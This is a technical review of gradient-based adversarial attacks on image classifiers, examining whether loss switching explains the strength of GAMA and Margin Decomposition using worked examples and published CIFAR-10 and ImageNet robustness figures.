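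The example cannot work with ε = 0.4. Class 2 is 0.547 behind the true class and can gain at most 0.758 per unit of distance, so its boundary is 0.72 away. Class 3 is 0.593 behind but can gain up to 1.185 per unit, so its boundary is 0.50 away. Both boundaries lie outside the circle, so no point in it is misclassified, although the paper reports that cross-entropy finds one. One of the printed numbers is presumably wrong.

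With ε = 0.6, the example behaves as the paper describes. The margin loss follows class 2 because it starts with a higher logit than class 3. The first step takes the input to the edge of the circle at about (0.10, −0.57), where class 2 is still 0.09 behind. Class 3 is now much further behind, so the gradient keeps pointing towards class 2. The projection then returns every later step to the same point.

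Cross-entropy weighs both wrong classes. Its gradient is

p₂ · (0.7, 0.29) + p₃ · (−0.55, 1.05)

where the two vectors are the directions in which classes 2 and 3 gain fastest on the true class. The probabilities p₂ and p₃ are almost equal at first (0.27 and 0.26), so the horizontal parts nearly cancel and the vertical parts add up. The input moves almost straight up, which helps class 3 far more than class 2. After one step, class 3 is only 0.01 behind the true class, and after the second it is ahead.

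The paper's figure shows a run that starts with the margin loss and switches to cross-entropy halfway. The run gets stuck on the margin loss and succeeds after the switch. But cross-entropy alone would also have succeeded, so at this radius the example only illustrates the benefit of trying both losses. Switching from the margin loss to cross-entropy is also the less successful order in the experiments.

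A slightly smaller circle gives a better illustration of the main result. The next table shows where each attack ends up, measured by the highest wrong logit minus the true one, so a positive number means an error:

| Limit ε | Margin | CE | Margin, then CE | CE, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 0.60 | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.12 |

At ε = 0.52, the attack fails with either loss alone and when it starts with the margin loss, but succeeds when it switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss. Cross-entropy puts class 3 well ahead of class 2 but stops just short of the boundary, because part of its gradient still pushes towards class 2. The margin loss starts from that point with only class 3 as its target and crosses the boundary in one step. Pooling the results of two separate runs, one with each loss, would have missed this misclassification.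 The same happens for any ε between 0.50 and about 0.54.

The combined run avoids the failures of both losses. The margin loss pushes the attack toward a class it cannot reach, while cross-entropy pushes it toward more than one class at once, as it also does in Robey's linear example. However, the combined run's success depends on the round limit. If each coordinate may change independently by up to 0.4, as under the ℓ∞ limit in the image experiments, the top left corner is within the limit and misclassified. But sign steps on either loss go to the top right corner and stay there, so switching between the losses doesn't help.

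### Wider search or a better target?

The example suggests a simpler explanation than a wider search. Cross-entropy raises the scores of several wrong classes at once, and the classes most sensitive to changes in the image move ahead. The margin loss then concentrates on whichever wrong class is leading. If this explanation is right, the cross-entropy steps lead to a good target class, the margin-loss steps push the image into that class, and the switch itself has no special value.

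This account predicts the effect of order, which the wider-search account does not, since the attack changes loss in both orders. This account also explains why switching from the margin loss to DLR doesn't help, since neither loss does much to revise the choice of target. Antoniou and colleagues can also explain that result, because they require the two losses to be sufficiently different. But their requirement does not explain the effect of order. Cross-entropy and the margin loss are equally different in either order, yet switching was no better than two separate runs when the margin loss came first.

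Measurements of which class an attack targets also favour the simpler account. Yamamura and colleagues recorded the leading wrong class throughout their 2022 attacks, all of which used the margin loss. That class changed at least once on only 1.36% of CIFAR-10 pictures with Auto-PGD, but on 42.47% with their own optimiser, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions. Their attack finished with a different leading wrong class on 96.14% of the pictures that it broke and Auto-PGD missed, compared with 6.18% of those that both attacks broke. Attacks using the margin loss evidently tend to keep their first target class, and many of their failures seem to happen because they don't switch to another.

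The TRADES model provides another rough check. Gowal and colleagues lowered its robust accuracy to 53.70% with tuned ordinary PGD, using 180,000 gradient computations per picture, many of them in runs from new random starts. Antoniou and colleagues' switched attack reached 53.45% on the same model, at the same limit, with 100 gradient computations. The optimisers differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, many extra starts and steps with a single loss lowered accuracy less than one switch from cross-entropy to the margin loss, which is hard to explain if switching helps only by widening the search.

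*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the 2022 paper, provides the best evidence for the wider-search account. It modified the 2022 optimiser so that successive images would lie further apart. The leading wrong class then varied more, and the attack became stronger on most of 30 robust models, typically by 0.1 to 0.4 points over the earlier version. But the modification changed both the search direction and the step-size schedule, and the simpler account also predicts that the variety of targets should matter.

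The two accounts are partly compatible, because cross-entropy searches more widely than the margin loss in the sense that it pursues several classes. Another of the 2022 experiments bears on when a wide search is useful. The attack kept the margin loss and switched between the new optimiser and ordinary gradient steps. On one CIFAR-10 model, the new optimiser broke 55.77% of pictures when used throughout, and ordinary gradient steps alone broke 49.67%. Starting with the new optimiser and finishing with ordinary steps broke 55.77 to 55.84%, while the opposite order never exceeded 50.85%. The two optimisers differed most on this model, so the size of the effect is unusual, but the better order was again a broad search followed by a focused one.

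A cross-entropy attack also seems to have found the target class on a real image without causing an error. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows two altered copies of one CIFAR-10 image, both within the usual limit. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30.25% and the leading wrong class 20.24%, so the classifier is still right. In the second, the same wrong class has 57.45% and the true class 34.74%, so the classifier is wrong. Yet cross-entropy is higher for the first copy (1.196 against 1.057). At the first copy, only 29% of cross-entropy's upward push goes to the leading wrong class, and the other eight wrong classes share the rest. The margin loss would give the leading wrong class the whole push. The failure in the linear example therefore also occurs in a trained network, though one image cannot establish how common it is.

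Antoniou and colleagues did not record the leading wrong class at the switch, so the simpler account remains an inference. Their controls also do not separate the effect of the class choice from the effect of the position that the first stage reaches. The margin loss might do better after cross-entropy because it has a better target, because it starts closer to the boundary, or both.

Later attacks have used a similar order. By the pseudocode in their paper, Xie and colleagues start a single run of their full Probability Margin Attack by lowering the true class's probability, which gives the same sign steps as cross-entropy, and then maximise the probability margin. Liu and colleagues' attack also begins by lowering the true class's probability. It then goes through four more stages, each starting where the last one ended, with the loss

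(pₘ − pₜ) / (pₘ − p₍ₙ₎ + 10⁻¹⁰)

while the classifier is still right. Here p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-largest probability and n is the number of the stage. In the second stage, the second-largest probability is pₘ itself, so the denominator is a constant and the sign steps are those of the probability margin loss. The remaining stages push down the third-, fourth- and fifth-ranked classes in turn, much as DLR pushes down the third. The whole sequence then repeats.

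Liu and colleagues' staged attack raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES to 53.30% with 1,000 steps, compared with 52.86% for Auto-PGD with DLR. On a network trained with MART, which treats misclassified training pictures separately, the figures were 52.35% and 50.36%. The two attacks differ in their losses, stages and step schedules, so the results show that a staged attack can be strong, but not how much of its strength comes from the order of the losses.

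## Is GAMA's gain due to regularisation or to a change of loss?

After showing that loss switching works, Antoniou and colleagues suggest that it might also be why GAMA works. A GAMA run starts with a weight of 50 on the relaxation term and 1 on the probability margin, so they argue that the margin contributes almost nothing in the first few steps. GAMA would then optimise one loss early on and another later, like an attack that switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss. They present this as a possibility that needs further experiments.

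Sriramanan and colleagues originally proposed that the term improves the search for a high margin by smoothing the loss and giving the run a better initial direction. Antoniou and colleagues call this a regularising effect and read the GAMA paper as crediting the whole gain to it. That reading is slightly too strong, since the paper also credits the use of probabilities and the random start.

### What each explanation predicts

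In one sense, GAMA changes its loss by definition, since any added term changes a loss. Because λ falls after every step, Antoniou and colleagues count GAMA as switching losses throughout the first quarter of the run. But the same would be true of any attack with a fading term, so this description can't explain why GAMA is strong. It also fits poorly with their finding that switching between two similar losses gains nothing, because GAMA's losses at successive steps are almost identical. If a change of loss explains the gain, the gain must depend on how much the loss at the start differs from the loss at the end.

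The two explanations differ on what matters in the early steps. If the term works as a regulariser, it helps the attack optimise the margin, so the margin should still matter in those steps. The attack's strength should then depend on the balance between the margin and the term. The term should also help with other base losses and in short attacks, where the first few directions matter most.

If GAMA works by changing the loss, its early steps could ignore the margin altogether, or follow cross-entropy, without weakening the attack. Any sufficiently large λ would work, but the added term would have to disappear early enough for the margin to determine the final steps.

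### Does the margin count for nothing at first?

The relaxation term's gradient is zero at the clean image and grows as the probabilities move, so a weight of 50 to 1 does not give the term 50 times the margin's influence throughout the attack. At λ = 50, its gradient with respect to a class's probability matches the margin's in size once that probability has changed by 0.01. The ratio is 15 to 1 after a change of 0.15 and reaches 50 to 1 only after a change of 0.5.

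If an attack started at the clean image, the margin loss alone would therefore determine its first step, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the 50:1 argument. GAMA starts from a noisy image, so the added term may influence the first step a little.

The argument is stronger from the second step on, because a first step of 2ε is likely to change the probabilities by much more than 0.01. The four-class example from the discussion of GAMA's gradient illustrates these later steps. B is the leading wrong class, but C has gained more probability. The table shows how each loss divides its upward push among the three wrong classes' logits.

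| Loss | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin alone | 76% | 19% | 6% |
| Squared distance alone | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| GAMA at λ = 50 | 40% | 52% | 9% |
| Cross-entropy | 44% | 42% | 13% |

Removing the margin from GAMA's loss would hardly change the push in this example. The push is much closer to cross-entropy's than to the probability margin's, which suggests that early GAMA steps and early cross-entropy steps could have similar effects. However, this is only one invented example, and the regularising term makes no difference when only the probabilities of the true class and the leading wrong class have changed.

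Antoniou and colleagues also describe the term as a squared error between logit vectors, whereas GAMA compares probabilities. The difference matters for their argument because logits are unbounded, while a probability can change by at most 1. Adding the same number to every logit can also increase the distance between logit vectors without changing the probabilities. This mistake does not affect their measurements of GAMA, because they ran the official code.

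### Adding the parts one at a time

Sriramanan and colleagues measured how much each part of GAMA contributes on one CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES. They started from PGD with cross-entropy and added the parts in turn. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | 100 steps, one run | 100 steps, five runs | 10 steps, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61 | 55.27 | 56.70 |
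| Logit margin | 54.19 | 54.07 | 55.04 |
| Probability margin | 53.94 | 53.80 | 54.87 |
| Probability margin and squared distance | 53.73 | 53.54 | 54.96 |
| Full GAMA | 53.29 | 53.17 | 54.95 |

Over a single run of 100 steps, the changes lower robust accuracy by 2.32 points in total. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin accounts for 1.42 points, and measuring the margin in probabilities for another 0.25. Adding the squared distance accounts for 0.21, and moving to full GAMA for 0.44. More than 70% of the gain over ordinary PGD therefore comes from the choice of base loss. A NeurIPS reviewer of Sriramanan and colleagues' paper similarly objected that the margin loss seemed to contribute much more than the new term.

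The last 0.44 points are hard to attribute. Sriramanan and colleagues credit both the gradual decay of λ and the random start at a corner of the ball, but no row changes one without the other. They also don't specify whether λ already decays in the fourth attack. If it does, the corner start accounts for the 0.44 points and the term for only 0.21. If it doesn't, the term and its decay together could account for as much as 0.65. If the corner start does no harm, the term therefore contributes between 0.21 and 0.65 points on this network, or 21 to 65 pictures.

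Two details suggest that the start matters less than the decay. In every row, five runs gave a lower figure than one run, so the earlier attacks presumably also used random starts, but of another kind. If those attacks used GAMA's step sizes, their first step of 2ε moved every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its interval, wherever the value had started. The start could then influence later steps only through the first gradient, and perhaps as the reference point for the squared distance.

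In the 10-step attacks, λ stayed constant. Adding the squared distance to the probability margin raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points in a single run and lowered it by 0.01 over five runs, so it did not usefully strengthen the attack. This result is evidence against the idea that the term gives better early directions, because those directions should matter most in a short attack. It is what we would expect if the gain came from changing the loss, since the loss never changed here. But a constant λ also removes the gradual decay that graduated optimisation requires, so the result is compatible with the regularisation explanation too.

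### Varying the weight and its decay

A separate experiment varied only λ and its schedule. Sriramanan and colleagues attacked networks they had trained themselves, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. They added the squared distance either to the probability margin, as GAMA does, or to cross-entropy. When λ was constant, it was 10 or 40 for CIFAR-10 and 20 or 140 for ImageNet-100. The table again gives robust accuracy in per cent.

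| λ during the attack | CIFAR-10, margin | CIFAR-10, CE | ImageNet-100, margin | ImageNet-100, CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | 48.40 | 52.93 | 30.14 | 36.66 |
| Constant, lower value | 49.78 | 52.83 | 32.80 | 35.76 |
| Constant, higher value | 51.74 | 53.63 | 35.18 | 35.64 |
| 50, falling to zero over 25 steps | 47.76 | 52.80 | 29.24 | 36.58 |
| 100, falling to zero over 25 steps | 47.92 | 52.75 | 29.34 | 36.66 |
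| 50, falling to zero over 50 steps | 47.88 | 52.73 | 29.40 | 36.56 |
| 50, falling to zero over 100 steps | 50.64 | 53.00 | 32.22 | 36.58 |

With the standard schedule, the term lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on ImageNet-100. Since nothing else appears to have changed, this is the best available measurement of the term's own effect. But these were unusual networks, trained explicitly to keep this same squared distance small, so the effect on other networks could be larger or smaller.

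When λ stayed constant, the added term weakened the margin attack by 1.38 to 5.04 points. The attack was also weaker when λ reached zero only at the end of the run. λ was then still about 20 at step 60, when the step size first dropped, so the small final steps did not maximise the margin alone.

These failures are also evidence that the term does not act much like the margin after the first step, contrary to the NeurIPS reviewer's expectation. If it did, leaving it in place would do no harm.

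The cross-entropy results are harder to explain by regularisation. A term that generally smooths the loss, or protects it from random local gradients, should help cross-entropy as well. But with the standard schedule, adding the term to cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on ImageNet-100. A simple explanation is that cross-entropy already pushes towards several wrong classes at once, so a term that makes the early steps do the same adds little.

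On ImageNet-100, the cross-entropy attack did gain about a point from the added term when λ stayed constant. Graduated optimisation cannot explain that gain, because the term never faded. A change in the final loss could explain it, since squaring favours a large rise in one wrong class over small rises in many, and cross-entropy does not. The evidence is mixed, because the higher constant λ weakened the cross-entropy attack on CIFAR-10.

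On the TRADES network, Sriramanan and colleagues found that the starting value of λ matters little, as one would expect if the early steps mostly follow the squared distance. If the true class's probability has fallen by 0.15, the squared-distance term outweighs the margin on that class whenever λ is above about 3.3. With a decay over 25 steps, λ stays above that value for 17 steps if it starts at 10, for 24 if it starts at 50 and for all 25 if it starts at 100.

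Sriramanan and colleagues also tracked accuracy and cross-entropy during an attack on a smaller TRADES network. GAMA reached lower accuracy and higher cross-entropy than an attack using the margin alone, and they consider the decay of λ crucial to the rise in cross-entropy. They conclude that the regularising term stops the attack from stalling. The curves are consistent with that, but they would probably look similar if the first 25 steps had simply used another loss. Their own account is close to loss switching, since they write that the term gives "the right initialization" and that "switching to the true maximum-margin optimization objective is important".

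The NeurIPS reviewer who had asked for experiments on what the term does raised the paper's score after the authors' response, but did not raise it further because such experiments were still missing.

### Loss switching with GAMA's step sizes

Antoniou and colleagues compared GAMA with their three-stage attack, which uses cross-entropy, then the logit margin, then DLR. Both attacks took 100 steps and followed GAMA's step-size schedule. On the TRADES network from the ablation, both reduced robust accuracy to 53.29%. Across 15 CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy under loss switching was lower than under GAMA on 11, the same on two and slightly higher on two. Apart from one outlier, the differences were at most 0.20 percentage points, and the median difference was 0.06 points in favour of switching, or six images.

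Changing only the step schedule, from short fixed steps to GAMA's schedule, lowered the average robust accuracy under loss switching by 0.13 points, about as much as the difference between the attacks. Comparing the attacks without matching their step sizes would therefore have been misleading.

The attacks still differed in several other ways:

| Feature | GAMA | Loss switching |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss | Probability margin plus squared distance | Cross-entropy |
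| Final loss | Probability margin | Logit margin, then DLR |
| Change of loss | Gradual, over 25 steps | Abrupt, after one third and two thirds of the run |
| Start | Random corner of the ball | Clean picture |
| Picture returned | The last one, in the printed algorithm | The best one found during the run |

The difference in the final row favours switching if GAMA's official code follows the printed algorithm. An attack that returns only its last image loses any success that later steps undo, and GAMA's large steps make such reversals likely before step 60. The small steps at the end should limit the number of lost successes, so this may affect only a few images, but many of the leads are no larger.

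GAMA has the advantage of a stronger final loss, at least on the TRADES network, where the probability margin was 0.25 points stronger than the logit margin in the ablation. Loss switching still reached 53.29% there without using the probability margin. If the two papers' baselines are comparable, loss switching gained 0.90 points over the logit margin alone, while GAMA gained 0.65 over the probability margin alone.

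To check whether the clean start had given switching an advantage, Antoniou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random starts at corners of the ball. Switching was ahead on 13 of the 15 models, GAMA was ahead on one by a single picture, and they tied on one. The starting point therefore does not explain the earlier result. The smallest differences mean little, since robust accuracy under GAMA was one to three pictures higher on three models with five starts than in the original single run.

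The model trained with GAIRAT is the outlier. GAMA left it with 60.72% accuracy, and switching left it with 59.62%. This gap of 110 pictures is far too large to be chance, and it was still 84 pictures with five random starts. GAMA was even weaker than plain PGD with the logit margin and short fixed steps, which left 60.40%.

Antoniou and colleagues call the case extreme but do not explain it. Cross-entropy alone is much weaker than the margin loss on this model, so a loss that pushes towards many classes at once may waste steps here. Yet switching also starts with such a loss, cross-entropy, and still does well. GAMA's squared distance or its probability margin could be the cause, but they did not run the probability margin alone. Whatever the cause, the two attacks can perform very differently on the same model, which makes it hard to treat GAMA as just another form of loss switching.

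### Why equal strength does not prove the same cause

Even an exact tie would show only that an attack can match GAMA without the relaxation term, not that both attacks are strong for the same reason. In Sriramanan and colleagues' tests on the TRADES network, the full AutoAttack left 53.18% accuracy, only 0.11 points below both GAMA and loss switching. Strong attacks can barely differ on such a model, whatever makes them strong. Yu and Xu's rescaled cross-entropy, which neither adds a term nor changes its formula during the run, left 53.22% on a TRADES model.

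The switching results also bear on why the squared distance should be better than cross-entropy, a question raised in the NeurIPS reviews of Sriramanan and colleagues' paper. The results suggest that it isn't better, since cross-entropy works at least as well in the early steps on most models. But this evidence is indirect, because Antoniou and colleagues either used cross-entropy first and then the logit margin, or mixed the two in fixed proportions. They did not add cross-entropy to the probability margin with a weight that falls to zero, which would have been the closest substitute for GAMA's term.

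### Training with single-step attacks

The best argument that the benefit does not depend on switching losses comes from training. Sriramanan and colleagues also proposed guided adversarial training (GAT), in which the attack on each training picture takes only one step and so cannot switch losses. The attack adds noise to the picture, then takes a sign step on cross-entropy plus the weighted squared distance. The network learns to classify the clean picture correctly while keeping its outputs on the clean and altered pictures close.

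They trained versions of a small CIFAR-10 network with and without the squared distance in the attack and in the training loss. The figures in this table measure the trained network's robustness, so higher is better.

| Distance in the attack | Distance in the training loss | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 34.23 | 33.16 |
| Yes | No | 33.57 | 32.29 |
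| No | Yes | 51.80 | 44.21 |
| Yes | Yes | 51.50 | 46.52 |
| In alternate training steps | Yes | 53.08 | 47.30 |

When the training loss included the distance, adding it to the attack as well raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.21% to 46.52%. The attack took only one step, so switching losses within a run cannot have caused this gain, and the term can evidently help in another way.

This doesn't show that the term makes a single-step attack stronger. With the ordinary training loss, adding the term to the attack reduced the trained network's robustness by 0.87 points. The benefit appeared only when training penalised the same distance that the attack increased. In that case, the attack finds pictures on which the penalty is large, so the network gets more training in reducing it. This match between attack and training could explain the gain even if the altered pictures fooled the network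 no more often. The table reports the robustness of the trained networks but not the success rate of the single-step attack.

Accuracy also varies between training runs. Six retrained copies of the full method had accuracies between 51.70% and 52.35% under PGD, all below the 53.08% in the table. The gain of 2.31 points under AutoAttack is larger than this variation. The further gain of 0.78 points from using the term only in alternate training steps may be due to chance, because each row of the table seems to come from a single trained network.

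The benefit mostly disappeared when training used longer attacks. Sriramanan and colleagues added ten-step GAMA attacks to TRADES training in alternate steps, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.87 points on the small network and 0.14 on a larger one. They argue that single-step training depends on the strength of its attacks, whereas multi-step training is now limited by the amount of data. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the training results give little evidence about why a 100-step attack improves.

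### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs GAMA without the margin in its early steps, or with the added term cut off abruptly. The closest later evidence comes from attacks built for other purposes.

Xie and colleagues' full Probability Margin Attack switches to the same final loss as GAMA, also after 25 of 100 steps, but it does so abruptly. In a single run, its first stage amounts to cross-entropy, with no squared-distance term. On all 29 models, this attack left robust accuracy 0.52 to 1.06 points lower than PGD with the probability margin throughout. GAMA's advantage over the probability margin on the TRADES network was 0.65 points. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the step sizes may too, but it suggests that an abrupt change of loss at the same point in the run can produce a gain as large as GAMA's.

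An even briefer change of loss can help. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) changed only the loss used in Auto-PGD's initialisation. They describe using cross-entropy for the gradient computed before the main loop and DLR for all later gradients. This lowered robust accuracy on all 12 models they tested, by 0.18 to 1.10 points compared with using DLR throughout.

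That result supports Sriramanan and colleagues' emphasis on the initial direction, but it was obtained without a relaxation term. It also makes GAMA's random corner start harder to dismiss. If the first gradient alone can make a difference of half a point or more, that start could account for much of the unexplained 0.44 points in GAMA's ablation.

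## Does splitting the margin loss help because its gradients are unbalanced?

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that loss switching also explains the strength of Margin Decomposition (MD), an attack that maximises one term of the margin loss first and then the whole loss. The two terms are the largest wrong-class logit, zₘ, and the negative of the true-class logit, −zₜ. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) designed MD for a different reason. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, they argue that on some networks one term has a much steeper gradient than the other, so an attack on the whole margin follows the steeper term to a poor point. A longer journal version, *Imbalanced gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), keeps this argument and covers more networks and rival attacks.

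### How one half can take over

The illustration in both versions has a single input value x and two classes. The classifier is correct at x = 0, and the attacker may change x by up to 2 in either direction. Increasing x lowers the true class's logit quickly and the wrong class's logit slowly. This raises the margin, so the attack goes to x = 2, where the classifier is still correct. The errors are at negative x, where the wrong class's logit rises as x decreases.

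Following the steeper half is the quickest way to raise the margin from the current point. It does harm only when that half soon stops improving and the other half would have led to a misclassification. Imbalance is thus one way an attack can end up at a local maximum.

To measure it, Ma and colleagues look only at the pixel values where the two halves pull in opposite directions. At each of these, the half with the larger gradient decides which way the pixel moves. They add up the sizes of the net gradients that each half wins, then divide the larger total by the smaller. Here is an invented example with four pixel values:

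| Pixel value | Gradient of zₘ | Gradient of −zₜ | Net gradient | Deciding half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | Both agree |
| 2 | −2 | +5 | +3 | −zₜ |
| 3 | +3 | −1 | +2 | zₘ |
| 4 | +1 | −4 | −3 | −zₜ |

The first pixel is excluded. The total is 3 + 3 = 6 where the true-class half dominates and 2 where the wrong-class half dominates, so the gradient imbalance ratio is 3.

The ratio's definition makes it depend partly on something that cannot affect the attack it is meant to explain. Suppose we add the same function of the picture to every logit, and the function's slope at the fourth pixel is −2. The predictions, the probabilities, the margin and the path of an attack on the margin all stay the same. But the two gradients at that pixel become −1 and −2, which have the same sign, so the pixel drops out and the ratio falls to 1.5.

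Still, Ma and colleagues found that its average over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images was much higher for networks trained with four unusual defences than for those trained with ordinary adversarial training. Two of these defences, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training, alter the training labels as well as the images. Feature scattering perturbs images using the network's internal features and softens the labels. Sensible adversarial training stops perturbing an image once its loss passes a threshold.

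On all four unusual networks, 20 steps of PGD on zₘ alone succeeded on more pictures than 20 steps on the whole margin. On the network with ordinary adversarial training, the whole margin was stronger than either term alone. Cross-entropy did about as well as −zₜ alone on the four unusual networks, which suggests that the true class's logit dominates cross-entropy too. In one example from the interpolation network, the margin stayed flat along the direction that lowers the true class's logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction. The attack could succeed there by raising the true class's logit, because the wrong class's logit rose faster.

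Vanishing gradients don't seem to be the cause. PGD made these networks misclassify every image at ε = 255/255, whereas it failed on some of the ballot classifiers even at that limit. Randomly sampling 100,000 points around each of 1,000 images that had survived PGD also found no errors.

### The Margin Decomposition attack

A run of MD has 100 steps by default:

1. Start from a random point in the ball.
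2. For the first 20 steps, take sign steps on one half of the margin. The step size falls along a cosine curve from 2ε to almost zero.
3. For the other 80 steps, take sign steps on the whole margin. The step size jumps back to 2ε and falls again.
4. On the next restart, use the other half in the first stage.

Ma and colleagues see the first stage as a search for a good starting point. They tried first stages of 5 to 50 steps on the four unusual networks and got the best results with 20 steps, or 25 for bilateral training. Starting with a large step size also clearly helped.

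On the interpolation network, the full attack succeeded on 45.18% of the test images. Leaving out the second stage, which uses the whole margin, reduced this to 44.53%, and putting the whole margin first reduced it to 43.17%. The order matters here, as it does when an attack switches between cross-entropy and the margin. But using only the separate halves of the margin was nearly as successful as the full attack, which would be unexpected if the whole margin were needed in the second stage.

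### Which defences it weakened

The 2020 version tested 17 CIFAR-10 defences. On six of them, MD lowered robust accuracy by more than two points compared with the best rival single attack. The journal version covers 24 defences, four of them on ImageNet, and reports a drop of more than one point on 11. The next table shows the four networks with the high imbalance ratios, followed by two others. ODI (output diversified initialisation) is an attack whose first two steps push the logits in a random direction.

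| Defence | PGD | ODI | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 50.85 | 52.87 | 43.96 | 45.07 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 44.89 | 51.82 | 43.78 | 42.16 |
| Bilateral training | 61.20 | 44.73 | 46.36 | 43.79 | 39.39 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61 | 46.32 | 50.54 | 42.24 | 39.91 |
| MART | 55.84 | 53.43 | 52.90 | 51.80 | 51.50 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 54.83 | 53.66 | 53.50 | 52.74 |

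PGD overestimated the robustness of the first four networks by at least 20 points, far more than the difference between most attacks on ordinary robust models. Running PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered its estimates by less than two points.

MD's lead over the best rival is much smaller, and it shrank between the two versions. In the 2020 version, MD was 5.78 points ahead on adversarial interpolation and 6.41 ahead on sensible training. The journal version added FAB to the comparison, which left MD 1.11 points behind on adversarial interpolation and 2.33 ahead on sensible training. Ma and colleagues think FAB avoids imbalance by searching outside the ball first.

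They also report that MD alone beat the leaderboard's AutoAttack figures for two ImageNet networks. However, they give one of these networks a clean accuracy of 53.82%, while Antoniou and colleagues list 55.62% for what appears to be the same network. The figures probably come from different images, so the comparison doesn't show much.

Most of the drop from PGD to MD can be achieved without splitting the margin. Auto-PGD with DLR, which never splits it, achieves between 49% and 72% of the drop on the first four networks. ODI achieves between 69% and 90%, with the same number of restarts and the same small steps (a tenth of ε) as PGD. ODI finishes with the margin loss, but PGD did no better with that loss than with cross-entropy on these networks, so two early steps in a random direction seem to make most of the difference. Ma and colleagues say that ODI's random weights also relieve imbalance.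 They may be right, but ODI also changes its loss early in the run, so its results fit both explanations.

### Does measured imbalance predict the drop?

The four networks with the large drops all have high ratios, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio cannot predict how far PGD overestimates robustness. MART has a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, yet MD's robustness estimate was 4.34 points below PGD's for MART and 20.70 points below it for sensible adversarial training. Ma and colleagues explain that the ratio describes only the current point and can fall during an attack. On five images they tracked, it fell within a few steps whichever loss the attack used, but it kept falling towards 1 only when the attack used zₘ alone.

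A closer test would compare, within one network, the images that only MD breaks with the images that both MD and PGD break. If imbalance stops PGD, the images that only MD breaks should have higher ratios. Ma and colleagues report only averages for whole networks and curves for a few images.

Results from attacks that make one run per wrong class partly support this account. Ma and colleagues compared a targeted MD with targeted versions of DLR, FAB and the plain margin. On 16 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks, MD came within 0.06 points of the best rival. It led clearly on the other four, by 0.27 to 1.33 points, and three of those were trained with feature scattering, bilateral or sensible training. On the adversarial interpolation network, targeted DLR matched MD to within one image. So splitting the margin still helps on most of the networks with high imbalance, even when the attack does not have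 to choose a target.

The main experiment on cause concerns label smoothing, a training method that replaces a label such as "certainly a cat" with a softer mixture of classes. It encourages the network to give all wrong classes similar logits. Ma and colleagues argue that this flattens the gradients of those logits and leaves the true class's logit dominant. They trained networks with and without heavy smoothing, and the smoothed networks had higher imbalance ratios. The journal version also includes a run of MD with the whole margin in place of the split loss:

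| Training | PGD | MD's procedure, whole margin | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 7.87 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial | 47.25 | 48.47 | 46.31 |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 48.67 | 48.37 | 46.60 |

Smoothing made the ordinary network look slightly robust to PGD, though it had almost no robustness. But MD's procedure reveals this even without splitting the loss, so the large steps are probably responsible.

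The adversarially trained networks are more troublesome for the imbalance account. Splitting the margin gained 2.16 points without smoothing and 1.77 with it. If the gain came from relieving imbalance, it should have been larger on the smoothed network. It was slightly smaller, and it was substantial on a network whose gradients were fairly well balanced to begin with. (These are single networks, and Ma and colleagues say that adversarial training suppresses much of the imbalance from smoothing, so a small reversal shouldn't count for too much.)

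The effect of smoothing on PGD also differs a lot between the two versions. PGD overestimated the smoothed network's robustness relative to MD by 6.61 points in the 2020 version and by 2.07 points on the journal version's networks.

### The case for switching

Antoniou and colleagues base their objection on the three losses their own attack uses: cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. Each combines several logits, so all three should suffer from imbalance, and an attack that only switches between them should do worse than MD. With a cosine schedule like MD's, their three-stage attack left a lower robust accuracy than MD on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 models. They report an average improvement of 0.15 points, but that average covers only those 13 models. Over all 15 it is about 0.12 points, or 12 images. With five restarts, their attack did better than MD on 12 models, tied on one and did worse on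 two, with an average lead of 0.10 points.

This is decent evidence that an attack doesn't need to split the margin to match MD on ordinary robust models. It is much weaker evidence about why MD works where imbalance is severe, because none of the four networks with the 20-point drops is among the 15. Two of the 15 are among the 11 defences that Ma and colleagues consider somewhat imbalanced, and switching beat MD on those two by 7 and 11 pictures.

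"Several logits" also does not by itself imply "imbalanced". Imbalance depends on where the image is in input space, and a cross-entropy stage moves the image. The margin stage might then start from a point where the two halves are better matched. Switching would then be a way of relieving imbalance, not an alternative to relieving it. Antoniou and colleagues did not measure the ratio at the switch, so their results can't rule this out.

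The two attacks may not have been very different. A single run of MD uses only one half of the margin loss in its first stage, and according to the numbering in the printed algorithm, that half is −zₜ. MD would therefore first lower the true class's logit and then maximise the margin, which is close to starting with cross-entropy. If the official code uses the same numbering, a near tie is unsurprising. Five restarts also use the other half, but they changed the average gap by only about two images.

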